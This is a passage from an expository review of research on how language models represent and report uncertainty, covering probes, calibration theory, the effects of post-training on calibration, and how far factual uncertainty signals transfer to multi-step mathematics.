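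The two models tend to be unsure in the same places, which could make the task too easy. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore also trained probes on tokens for which the small model had about the same level of uncertainty, so the probes could learn almost nothing from that level alone. Their labels are imperfect because the large model lacks some facts too, and the labels then treat those tokens as open-ended. But the result suggests that pretraining alone gives a model some internal sign that it is missing a fact.

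### How a model recognises a familiar name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies a plausible source for part of this signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or tone.

Researchers asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for directions in the model's activations that were active on one group and not the other. One direction responded to known names of all four kinds, including Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown names, including "Michael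 Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The directions that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, the researchers added them to its hidden states. Adding a large multiple of the "unknown" direction from the end of a name onwards made the smaller Gemma chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions. It even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

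The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so this experiment shows that the direction can cause refusals but not that it normally does. The reverse experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

The directions came from the base model, which had no training in declining questions, so later training apparently gave an existing signal a new use. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. *Attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another, and some of them retrieve facts about a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduces that attention, which interferes with recall.

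A model can recognise an entity's name without knowing a particular fact about the entity, so Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a direction that predicts wrong answers when the model does answer. They found one with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction responds to statements that something is unknown, such as that the cause of a fire is under investigation. But when they asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still leaned towards "yes", so its answer didn't properly reflect the signal it had.

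The paper cautions that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to factual recall. This matters for reasoning because a conclusion may not follow from the facts even when the model is familiar with all of them.

### Whether recall and uncertainty share the same parts

A model could have separate machinery for estimating its uncertainty, or the estimate could be a by-product of looking up the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five question sets that rely mainly on recall. They trained a P(IK) probe on each model's last layer, then damaged the model and measured how its answers and the probe's confidence changed.

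Their most precise method was *causal tracing*. For a question such as "What musical instrument does Terence Blanchard play?", they first ran the model normally. They then replaced the input vectors for the name with zeros, which removed the information needed to answer. In a third run, they kept the zeros but restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position. If this recovers most of the lost performance, the information must pass through that location.

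Let *m* be the probability of the correct first token and *p* the probe's confidence. If the same parts produce both, restoring any one location should recover the same fraction of each:

(*m* restored − *m* damaged) / (*m* normal − *m* damaged) = (*p* restored − *p* damaged) / (*p* normal − *p* damaged)

In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in *m* across locations. In 403 of 414 tests, each on one model and one question, it did significantly better than a version with the locations shuffled. The researchers also tried *ablation*, setting the output of a component to zero. When removing a component hurt accuracy, it tended to change the probe's confidence too. This relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but weaker than in the tracing experiment, typically explaining about a third of the variation.

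Teplica and colleagues conclude that the parts responsible for answering and for uncertainty are "largely, albeit not entirely, the same". The experiments are evidence against a large, independent uncertainty system, since removing one should change the probe's confidence without changing the answers. They are weaker evidence against a small system that takes the result of recall as its input, because damaging recall would damage that input too.

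When recall and uncertainty share a mechanism, the model can estimate its uncertainty with almost no extra work. But if recall fails while producing the same internal signals as success, the uncertainty estimate should fail too. Teplica and colleagues saw hints of this. Their tracing analysis excluded questions where the model gave the correct answer almost no probability, and they noted that when the probe was confidently wrong, it might be following the path that led to the model's wrong answer.

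### The objection that probes detect recall, not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, make this weakness their main argument. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". The association helps a model answer some questions about him correctly, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born there. In both cases the model strongly recalls something about Obama, so its hidden states may look much the same. (The paper's own example of a true completion is that Obama studied in Chicago. He didn't, which suggests how tempting the association is.)

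The researchers gave two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, more than 12,000 sentences to complete with a fact. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an *associated hallucination* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model was evidently relying on the name. They classed other wrong answers as *unassociated*, such as when a model gives Portland as an obscure person's birthplace because it has to name some city.

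For each type of error, they trained probes on 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 400 more. They also tried two simple scores that don't require hidden states. These are the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
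| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal detected errors about unfamiliar subjects well but wrong associations poorly. Page views did nearly as well as the probes on errors about unfamiliar subjects, even though they contain no information about the model. Much of what a probe detects in those cases could therefore be the subject's obscurity, which casts some doubt on claims about self-knowledge.

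Training the model to decline questions had the same limits. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse when it would make an unassociated error, it refused in 82% of new cases of that kind. But it refused in only 28% of cases where it would make an associated error, about the same as the 29.5% of cases where its answer would have been correct. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

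Such errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about.

The sorting method also makes the result less surprising. Cheang and colleagues picked out associated errors because they resembled correct answers in how much the model relied on the subject's name, so we should expect them to resemble correct answers on related measures too. They acknowledge this for attention and report similar results from two other kinds of intervention, but these also measure how strongly the model draws on what it has stored. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is poor but well above chance, so the hidden states did contain some information about which associations were wrong.

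Other studies suggest that some errors about familiar things look different from successful recall. The 2024 paper *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* examined cases where a model knew a fact but still answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model tended to skip the stage at which it normally extracts the fact, and its final output did not reach a notably high probability. A probe could in principle detect that difference.

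Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three open models passages that another model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. The models often repeated the falsehoods with about as little measured uncertainty as when they had answered correctly without the passage. Even so, probes on the models' hidden states predicted which answers were wrong better than uncertainty scores computed from the output probabilities did.

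This partly answers Cheang and colleagues by showing that hidden states can contain evidence of an error even when the model's output looks confident. But the probe may be detecting a conflict between a false passage and something the model has memorized. If the model's only strong memory is of Obama in Chicago, there is no such conflict to detect.

If the model has also learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, having it check its answer might help. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models catch more of their own false statements when they know more about the subject. Cheang and colleagues didn't test methods like P(True), in which a model judges its own answer. They did test methods that compare several sampled answers, and these also struggled with associated errors.

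The objection seems right about what these signals mostly measure, but it doesn't show that models fail to track factual uncertainty. A signal tracks uncertainty if it varies with how likely the answer is to be right, and ease of recall does, because most of what a model strongly remembers is true. Most of Llama's wrong answers were unassociated errors, and probes that Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture of both kinds of error still detected the unassociated ones with an AUROC of around 0.8. The probes did worse on associated errors, but this weakness is predictable, and the signal is still a useful proxy for truth. Since the signal for facts doesn't detect truth directly, it would be unfair to require a signal for reasoning to detect soundness directly.

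### How well current models are calibrated

Teplica and colleagues report how well their probes predicted whether open models would correctly answer short, mostly factual questions. The expected calibration error was below 7% in 37 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. However, a probe can have a low calibration error because it reflects how often the model is right overall, even if it rarely identifies the wrong answers. For example, Gemma 2 9B, one of the best models, answered 91% of a set of school science questions correctly, and its probe had a calibration error of only 3.5%. But the probe's *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, was just 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

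These models date from 2023 and 2024. For newer commercial models, outside researchers usually can't read the hidden states and have to rely on what the models write. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eleven datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it. For each hedge, such as "I think", they calculated the model's average confidence when using it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

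On new questions from the same dataset, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the average error grew to 0.26 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Gemini. GPT-5's "I think" can evidently mean different things on different tasks. Gemini's errors were smaller, but its hedges were less informative, because its average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, and even when it didn't hedge.

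Liu and Cohan compare a model's words with the consistency of its answers, not with the truth. A model that says every time that Obama was born in Chicago would count as fully confident, and stating it plainly would count as faithful. Ordinary accuracy tests check answers against the truth, but, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out, they don't distinguish a model that is confidently wrong from one that is wrong but suitably unsure. Better trivia scores therefore don't establish better calibration, and none of these results gives a calibration error for a 2026 model on short factual questions. The best-measured factual signals still come from small open models that are a few years old.

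## Why pretraining calibrates short answers but not chains of reasoning

A base model can have calibrated confidence even though nobody has marked its training text with the writer's confidence. The standard explanation starts with single tokens. Pretraining minimises *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that a model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. If "A" comes next in 70% of similar passages, the model minimises its loss by giving "A" a probability of 0.7.

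Pretraining can calibrate a model on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. It's less clear why this should work for "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share a meaning but not a first token, because pretraining never scores meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed how calibration could still extend to meanings, and predicted that it would fail when a model reasons before answering. Their work is the main support for the premise that pretraining rewards calibration on short answers but not on reasoned ones.

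### Agreement between samples as confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues measure *semantic confidence*, the share of fifty sampled responses in the largest group with the same meaning. If 35 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, semantic confidence is 0.7. A model is *semantically calibrated* if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other level.

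The measure describes the most common answer, which may not be the one a user receives. It also can't be seen in a single response. For trivia, the researchers needed a second model to decide which answers meant the same thing.

### The easy saving that miscalibration leaves

Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on how the model divides its probability between the leading answer and everything else is

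−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

using natural logarithms. If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6, this would fall to 0.673. To make the change, it would multiply the probability of every response in the leading group by about 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would keep their relative odds, and both would lose ground to Rome and Berlin.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment to the leading group's probability that depends only on the current semantic confidence can lower the model's loss. They call this condition *local loss optimality*. For a small adjustment at one level of confidence, the loss changes at a rate proportional to the gap between confidence and accuracy at that level. If the gap is zero at every level, no small adjustment lowers the loss, and because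 the loss curve is convex (bowl-shaped), no large one does either.

They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model can reduce its loss only slightly by correcting its confidence. For small errors, the reduction shrinks with the square of the error. Correcting a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, but correcting 0.61 to 0.6 lowers it by only about 0.0002. Pretraining therefore pushes a model much harder to fix large errors in its confidence than small ones.

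*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument with a cruder adjustment, which scales the probability of every response above one fixed threshold. This gives a weaker guarantee than a low expected calibration error, because confidence could still be wrong at other levels. The paper also concludes that a base model that never made errors would have to be miscalibrated.

### Why the model has to predict its own answer

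A model can't rescale finished responses, because it writes one token at a time. It has to get the same effect by changing the probability of each next token. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the change:

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (*r* − 1) × *g*]

where *r* is the factor for the leading group (0.64 in the example) and *g* is the probability that the response will end in the leading answer if this token comes next.

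In the example about France, a response that opens with "Paris" is certain to give the leading answer, so *g* is 1 and the model should multiply that token's probability by 0.64. A response that opens with "Rome" has a *g* of 0 and keeps its weight. "It's" could still lead to any of the cities, so *g* is about 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. These changes depend on the model's confidence at the start, which determines *r*, and on where each possible token is likely to lead. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has these quantities, a small circuit added to it can make the changes.

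The same rule is much harder to apply with a chain of thought. Nearly every opening ("First, let's find…") leads to the model's most common answer about equally often, so changing the probabilities of the openings would barely change how often the model reaches that answer. Once a trace reaches "8 + 12 =", the model might give "20" a probability of 0.999, and multiplying that by 0.64 and rescaling would still leave it above 0.998. The model has to make the adjustment between these points, at the choices that send a trace towards one answer or another. At each of these, it would have to predict which answer the choice leads to and whether that is the answer it usually reaches.

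The model only has to predict its own answer, not the correct one, but for a hard problem this may be nearly as difficult as solving it.

The remaining step is Nakkiran and colleagues' conjecture that pretraining finds any reduction in loss that is easy for the model to learn, even if it doesn't find the best possible model. The conjecture seems plausible, and an earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports it, but nobody has proved it for language models. They also assume that the test questions resemble the training text, so they wouldn't expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions, for example. A model that is well calibrated over thousands of trivia questions could still be confidently wrong about Obama's birthplace.

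The theory gives a condition under which calibration should appear. Calibration could still arise in some other way when that condition fails, and the theory doesn't predict whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested both base models and *instruct* models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions its makers chose to be hard for models), GSM8K's word problems, and a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

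| Model and answer style | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Instruct, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Instruct, chain of thought | Not tested | Underconfident on word problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately. Model size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its answers to the same question vary widely when it is likely to be wrong.

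Base models had calibrated confidence in their immediate answers to math word problems, even though these problems take several steps whether or not the model writes them down. The models lost that calibration when they wrote out their reasoning. As the theory implies, calibration in these experiments depended on whether a model could predict its answer from the question, not on whether the question tested facts or reasoning.

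The researchers also tested that explanation more directly. They trained small adapters, sets of extra weights added to a model, to output the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. In the chain-of-thought case, an adapter had to predict the answers that the model would have reached by reasoning, without producing the reasoning itself. The test covered fifteen cases on GSM8K, combining five Qwen2.5 base models with all three answer styles. The original model tended to be well calibrated when the adapter predicted the distribution well, but not when it predicted badly.

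Fifteen cases from one model family on one dataset is a small sample. Most of the badly predicted cases were the chains of thought, so any other difference between long and short answers could produce much the same pattern. The smallest model answering in full sentences is a more informative case, because it was hard to predict and poorly calibrated even though it wrote no chain of thought.

Whether models can predict their answers before reasoning probably depends on the problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes one study that decoded final answers early in the trace on easy multiple-choice questions, and another in which precise answers became readable only a step or two before the end. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a direct test for yes/no questions, which is to train a probe on the hidden state just after "Let's think step by step:"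 to predict the model's eventual answer. If the probe succeeds, the model already has the information that the calibration mechanism needs, and a chain of thought on that question shouldn't harm calibration much.

### Why the chains are underconfident

Base models were underconfident when they used chains of thought, although people often worry about overconfidence. On GSM8K, their most likely answer was almost always right, but they gave it too little probability.

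Suppose a base model answers 100 word problems, with 50 traces for each. On every problem, 30 traces reach the same leading answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, so the semantic confidence is 0.6. If the leading answer is right on 98 problems, the accuracy is 0.98, and the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

But suppose a user sees only one trace, picked at random. It has a 60% chance of being right on 98 problems and at most a 40% chance on the other two. It is therefore right about 59% of the time, so 0.6 is a good estimate for that user. The model looks underconfident only because semantic calibration scores the winner of a vote, and voting removes most of the slips.

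Majority voting doesn't remove errors in factual answers the way it can remove errors in reasoning. If a model only vaguely remembers someone's year of birth, fifty sampled answers may split 30 to 20 between two years, and the more common year might well be wrong. Drawing another fifty samples can't supply the missing fact. Reasoned answers can disagree because of slips that differ from trace to trace, and then the most common answer deserves more trust than its share of the samples suggests. But voting won't help if every trace misreads the problem in the same way.

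If the invented model's training text nearly always gives the right answer to problems like these, raising its confidence from 0.6 to 0.98 would lower the loss by about 0.42 per problem, nearly twenty times the reduction in the example about France. Pretraining would surely have raised the confidence if it could. That it stays at 0.6 fits the view that the model can't distinguish, while it is writing, the steps that lead to its usual answer from those that don't.

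A rival explanation is that long answers may scatter simply because they are long, whether or not they contain reasoning. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that the randomness in generated text matches the model's loss in the early steps but grows as the text gets longer. In training, a model always continues real text by one token, but when it writes a trace, it builds on its own earlier tokens, including any odd ones.

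The full-sentence answers in Nakkiran's experiments are too short to separate the two explanations. One could ask a base model to write 200 words about French geography before it names the capital. If its confidence in "Paris" stayed calibrated, length alone wouldn't explain poor calibration after a chain of reasoning.

### How later training can break calibration for facts too

The theory depends on cross-entropy being a *proper* loss, meaning that a model minimises it on average by giving the true probabilities. Many later kinds of training use objectives without this property.

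Suppose a model's leading answer to a factual question has a 60% chance of being right, and a single alternative has the other 40%. Reward training gives the model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the leading answer 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If it always gives the leading answer, the average is 0.6. The best policy is therefore to give the leading answer in all fifty samples, which raises semantic confidence to 1 while accuracy stays at 0.6. This effect doesn't depend on reasoning, so it also applies to one-word answers, such as the name of a capital city.

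Preference training doesn't tie probabilities to accuracy either, since it compares responses with each other. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral model with the same model after *supervised fine-tuning* (training on example responses with the usual cross-entropy loss) and after a further stage of *direct preference optimisation*, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The preference-trained version was badly calibrated, while the other two did better, as the theory predicts.

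In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured expected calibration error on TriviaQA for Olmo2 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference optimisation and 0.212 after training on rewards for verifiably right answers. When the base model scored the final version's answers, the error was only 0.027. Much of the added error seems to have come from supervised fine-tuning, even though its loss is a proper scoring rule.

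This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and the examples used in fine-tuning may not resemble trivia. The measures also differ, since Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. Still, fine-tuning may harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues blame "RL instruction-tuning" in one version of their abstract and "instruction-tuning procedures" in the ICLR 2026 version. The second, broader wording fits the Olmo2 figures better.

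Tan and colleagues also asked whether later training destroys the base model's calibration or only hides it. They trained a linear map from the final model's last hidden states to the base model's, then passed the map's output through the base model's output layer. The training used questions and the final model's own responses, but no correctness labels. These are the expected calibration errors on TriviaQA.

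| Model | Its own token probabilities | Base model scores the same answers | Linear map back to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Olmo2 7B Instruct | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The linear map recovered most of the base model's calibration, so the information must still have been in the final model's hidden states. The map worked less well on some harder factual datasets. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, it cut Llama's error from 0.453 to 0.249, which is still poor. Tan and colleagues didn't test complex reasoning, but on factual questions, at least, a model's output can be overconfident even when its hidden states contain a fairly good signal of its uncertainty.

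Details of the training algorithm cause some of the harm. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, the developer samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division pushes models towards overconfident predictions even when the reward is a proper score, and that predictions stayed calibrated without it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also warns that the division can encourage overconfidence in forecasting.

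For example, a model makes two forecasts, 0.90 and 0.99, for an event that has a 90% chance of happening. Under a logarithmic score, 0.99 does better by about 0.1 if the event happens and worse by 2.3 if it doesn't. On average 0.90 scores better, because the rare loss from forecasting 0.99 is so large. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The forecast of 0.99 then gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, so the algorithm favours it.

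Reward training therefore doesn't have to ruin calibration, and developers can change the rewards to protect it. For example, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also rewards right answers for agreeing with one another.

### Confidence before reasoning and after it

The theory only concerns what a model can predict before it writes its first token, but a user who has received a twenty-step argument wants to know how far to trust that argument.

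Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as

P(correct | question) and P(correct | question, trace, answer)

In the hypothetical word-problem example, the best estimate before reasoning is that every trace has about a 0.6 probability of reaching the right answer. After reasoning, a perfect judge would assign a probability of nearly 1 to the 30 traces that reached the right answer and nearly 0 to the other 20. A model could be very bad at estimating beforehand but good at estimating afterwards, because it can then read the trace.

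Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* when they trained one Qwen2.5 7B model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. They used the value at the first token to predict whether the model would solve a problem, and the average over a finished trace to choose between attempts at the same problem.

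The version with reward training had an average AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning, well below chance, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful of the three. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its traces raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the supervised version's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. The third version, which learned from a stronger model's token probabilities on its own traces, had the best AUROC before reasoning (0.644) but also lost accuracy when Li and colleagues filtered its traces by confidence.

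Reversing the scores behind the AUROC of 0.320 would give 0.680, better than any of the other versions, so the first-token measure did vary with difficulty, but in the wrong direction. Concentration on the first token is also a crude proxy for confidence, since it may only reflect how fixed the model's opening phrase has become. The figures before and after reasoning don't measure improvement on a single scale, because sorting problems by difficulty is a different task from sorting attempts at one problem. But they do show that a bad result before reasoning is a poor guide to the result after it.

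Nakkiran's theory may give some reason for optimism about judging finished arguments. If a base model reads a worked solution and then predicts whether "True" or "False" comes next, the chain of thought is part of the question and the answer is a single token, which is the easiest case for the theory. Given enough training text in which reliable verdicts follow worked solutions, the model's verdicts should be calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues' results with P(True) suggest that this calibration won't happen automatically, since those probabilities were poorly calibrated until the prompt included examples.

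Calibration wouldn't be enough, though, because a model can be calibrated and still be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one.

The theory allows any grouping of responses, so traces could also be grouped by whether their reasoning is sound instead of by their final answers. Calibration would then mean that the model writes sound arguments about as often as its training text contains them on similar questions. A model could meet that standard by imitating its sources, including their bad arguments, without any signal of which of its own arguments are bad.

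## Whether the signal for facts carries over to multi-step problems

Pretraining may not give a model calibrated confidence in its chains of reasoning, but the model might be able to reuse its signal for facts. If the same direction in the hidden states indicated that an answer would probably be right in both trivia and mathematics, the model would not need to learn a second signal. The argument that uncertainty is harder to learn for chains of reasoning rests on the assumption that no such shared direction exists.

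Researchers test whether the signal carries over by training a probe on one kind of question and scoring it on another. A bad score doesn't prove that the model has no signal for the second kind, so they also need a probe trained on that kind.

### A trivia probe on sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran both tests on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they learned a direction from trivia questions and scored it on five other question sets. They compared it with their text-only predictor, also trained on trivia, and with the confidence the model stated as a percentage. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models.

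| Test questions | Direction learned from trivia | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Single sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
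| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text-only predictor outperformed the direction on trivia for five of the six models, but the direction did better on cities and birth years for all six. The text-only predictor had probably learned which trivia topics are hard, while the direction reflects something that also holds for other facts.

The result for arithmetic is more surprising, since trivia questions look nothing like "531 times 955". The paper says the direction beats the best baseline by 28–39 points, but its scores show a lead of about 17–35 points for five models and a loss for the sixth and largest, Llama 3.3 70B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.84 and stated confidence had 0.91. Even so, a signal learned only from trivia ranked arithmetic problems well. The set seems to mix easy additions with three-digit multiplications, so the task may mostly be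 to tell hard products from easy sums.

The direction was close to useless on the word problems in GSM8K, and so were the baselines. Fitting the direction on more trivia questions didn't help, and its score on word problems stayed near chance throughout. About 2,560 trivia questions were enough to fit it as well as the full set of nearly 50,000 did.

The second premise relies on this failed transfer. But the same paper also reports how well probes did when trained on GSM8K itself.

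| Model | Trained and tested on trivia | Trained on trivia, tested on GSM8K | Trained and tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.500 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.688 | 0.501 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.660 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.721 | 0.503 | 0.659 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.670 | 0.502 | 0.671 |

These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs, for a probe with a fixed cut-off between "right" and "wrong", and they appear to weight right and wrong answers equally. The models solved between 11% and 44% of the word problems, yet the trivia probe's accuracy was almost exactly 0.500 for every model. Equal weighting would produce this result if the probe put nearly all the problems on the same side of its cut-off.

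All six models therefore had a signal for word problems that the trivia probe missed. In most of them it was slightly weaker than the signal for trivia. The gap was about 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 1 for DeepSeek's model and zero for Ministral. The comparison favoured trivia, because the researchers had chosen each model's layer by its score on trivia and had several times as many trivia questions to train on.

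The choice of layer also explains part of the failed transfer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction worked best on trivia at layer 76 of 80, where its AUROC on word problems was 0.499. At layer 32, its AUROC was 0.625 on word problems and rose from 0.835 to 0.979 on sums. With the best layer for each model, AUROCs on word problems ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, though these are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of many layers tried. Ministral's best layer was layer 2 of 36, where the model has done so little computation that the probe may be detecting something superficial, such as the length of the problem.

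The models also had to solve the word problems without writing any working. Each example in the prompt went straight from a problem to a boxed number. The probe therefore predicted whether a model could get the answer without writing out the steps, rather than whether it could get there by reasoning in writing. DeepSeek's model had learned to reason at length, but the researchers prompted it the same way as the others.

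### Reading the model after it has answered

A probe that reads only the question has to make its prediction before the model has answered. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and also probed the hidden states computed during the answer. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The researchers trained a separate probe for each dataset. These are the AUROCs for three of their four models on trivia and mathematical word problems.

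| Model | Trivia, end of question | Mathematics, end of question | Trivia, at the answer | Mathematics, at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The two instruct models had a slightly weaker signal for mathematics than for trivia before the answer, but all three models had a stronger signal for mathematics at the answer. If tracking were simply harder for multi-step problems, the signal at the answer should also have been weaker for mathematics.

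The mathematics set has only about 2,000 problems for training and 650 for testing, and some of its wrong answers may be easy to spot. An answer that a school needs 3.7 buses is obviously wrong, while a wrong birth year looks just like a right one. The probes also predict only whether the final number is right, not whether the working supports it.

Orgad and colleagues also had a model answer each question thirty times, then used the probe to pick the answer it scored as most likely to be right. This improved accuracy on mathematics as well as trivia. A probe that detected only how hard a question was would give all thirty answers about the same score, so these probes must also detect something about the individual answers.

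On mathematics, a probe trained on the hidden states of Mistral 7B Instruct distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.92. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct when asked, had an AUROC of at most 0.60. The hidden states contained information about mathematical errors that the model did not use when asked directly.

### How different the directions are

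Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on nine other datasets. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but a probe that ranked answers in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.3, was counted as 0.7. The transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token in its answer.

The exceptions were mostly among tasks that require similar skills. Probes carried over between three sets of factual questions, and between three sets that require common sense, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" signals of truth and no universal one. They also found that probes carried over from trivia to mathematics but less well in reverse, which they couldn't explain. This finding seems to conflict with the failure on GSM8K, though their probes read the model during or after its answer and so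 had more information available.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation of such failures. They trained probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic word problems and GSM8K. Their main model was Qwen2.5 7B, and the probes read its hidden state at the end of each answer. They measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

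Most pairs of directions had a similarity below 0.5. The directions for two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Similarity and successful transfer had a correlation of 0.59 across all pairs. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few of the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state as possible, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

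"Orthogonal" overstates the difference. Two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 is evidence that the directions have a good deal in common. The small overlap between sparse probes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when many of the numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together, two probes can pick different ones and still give similar scores.

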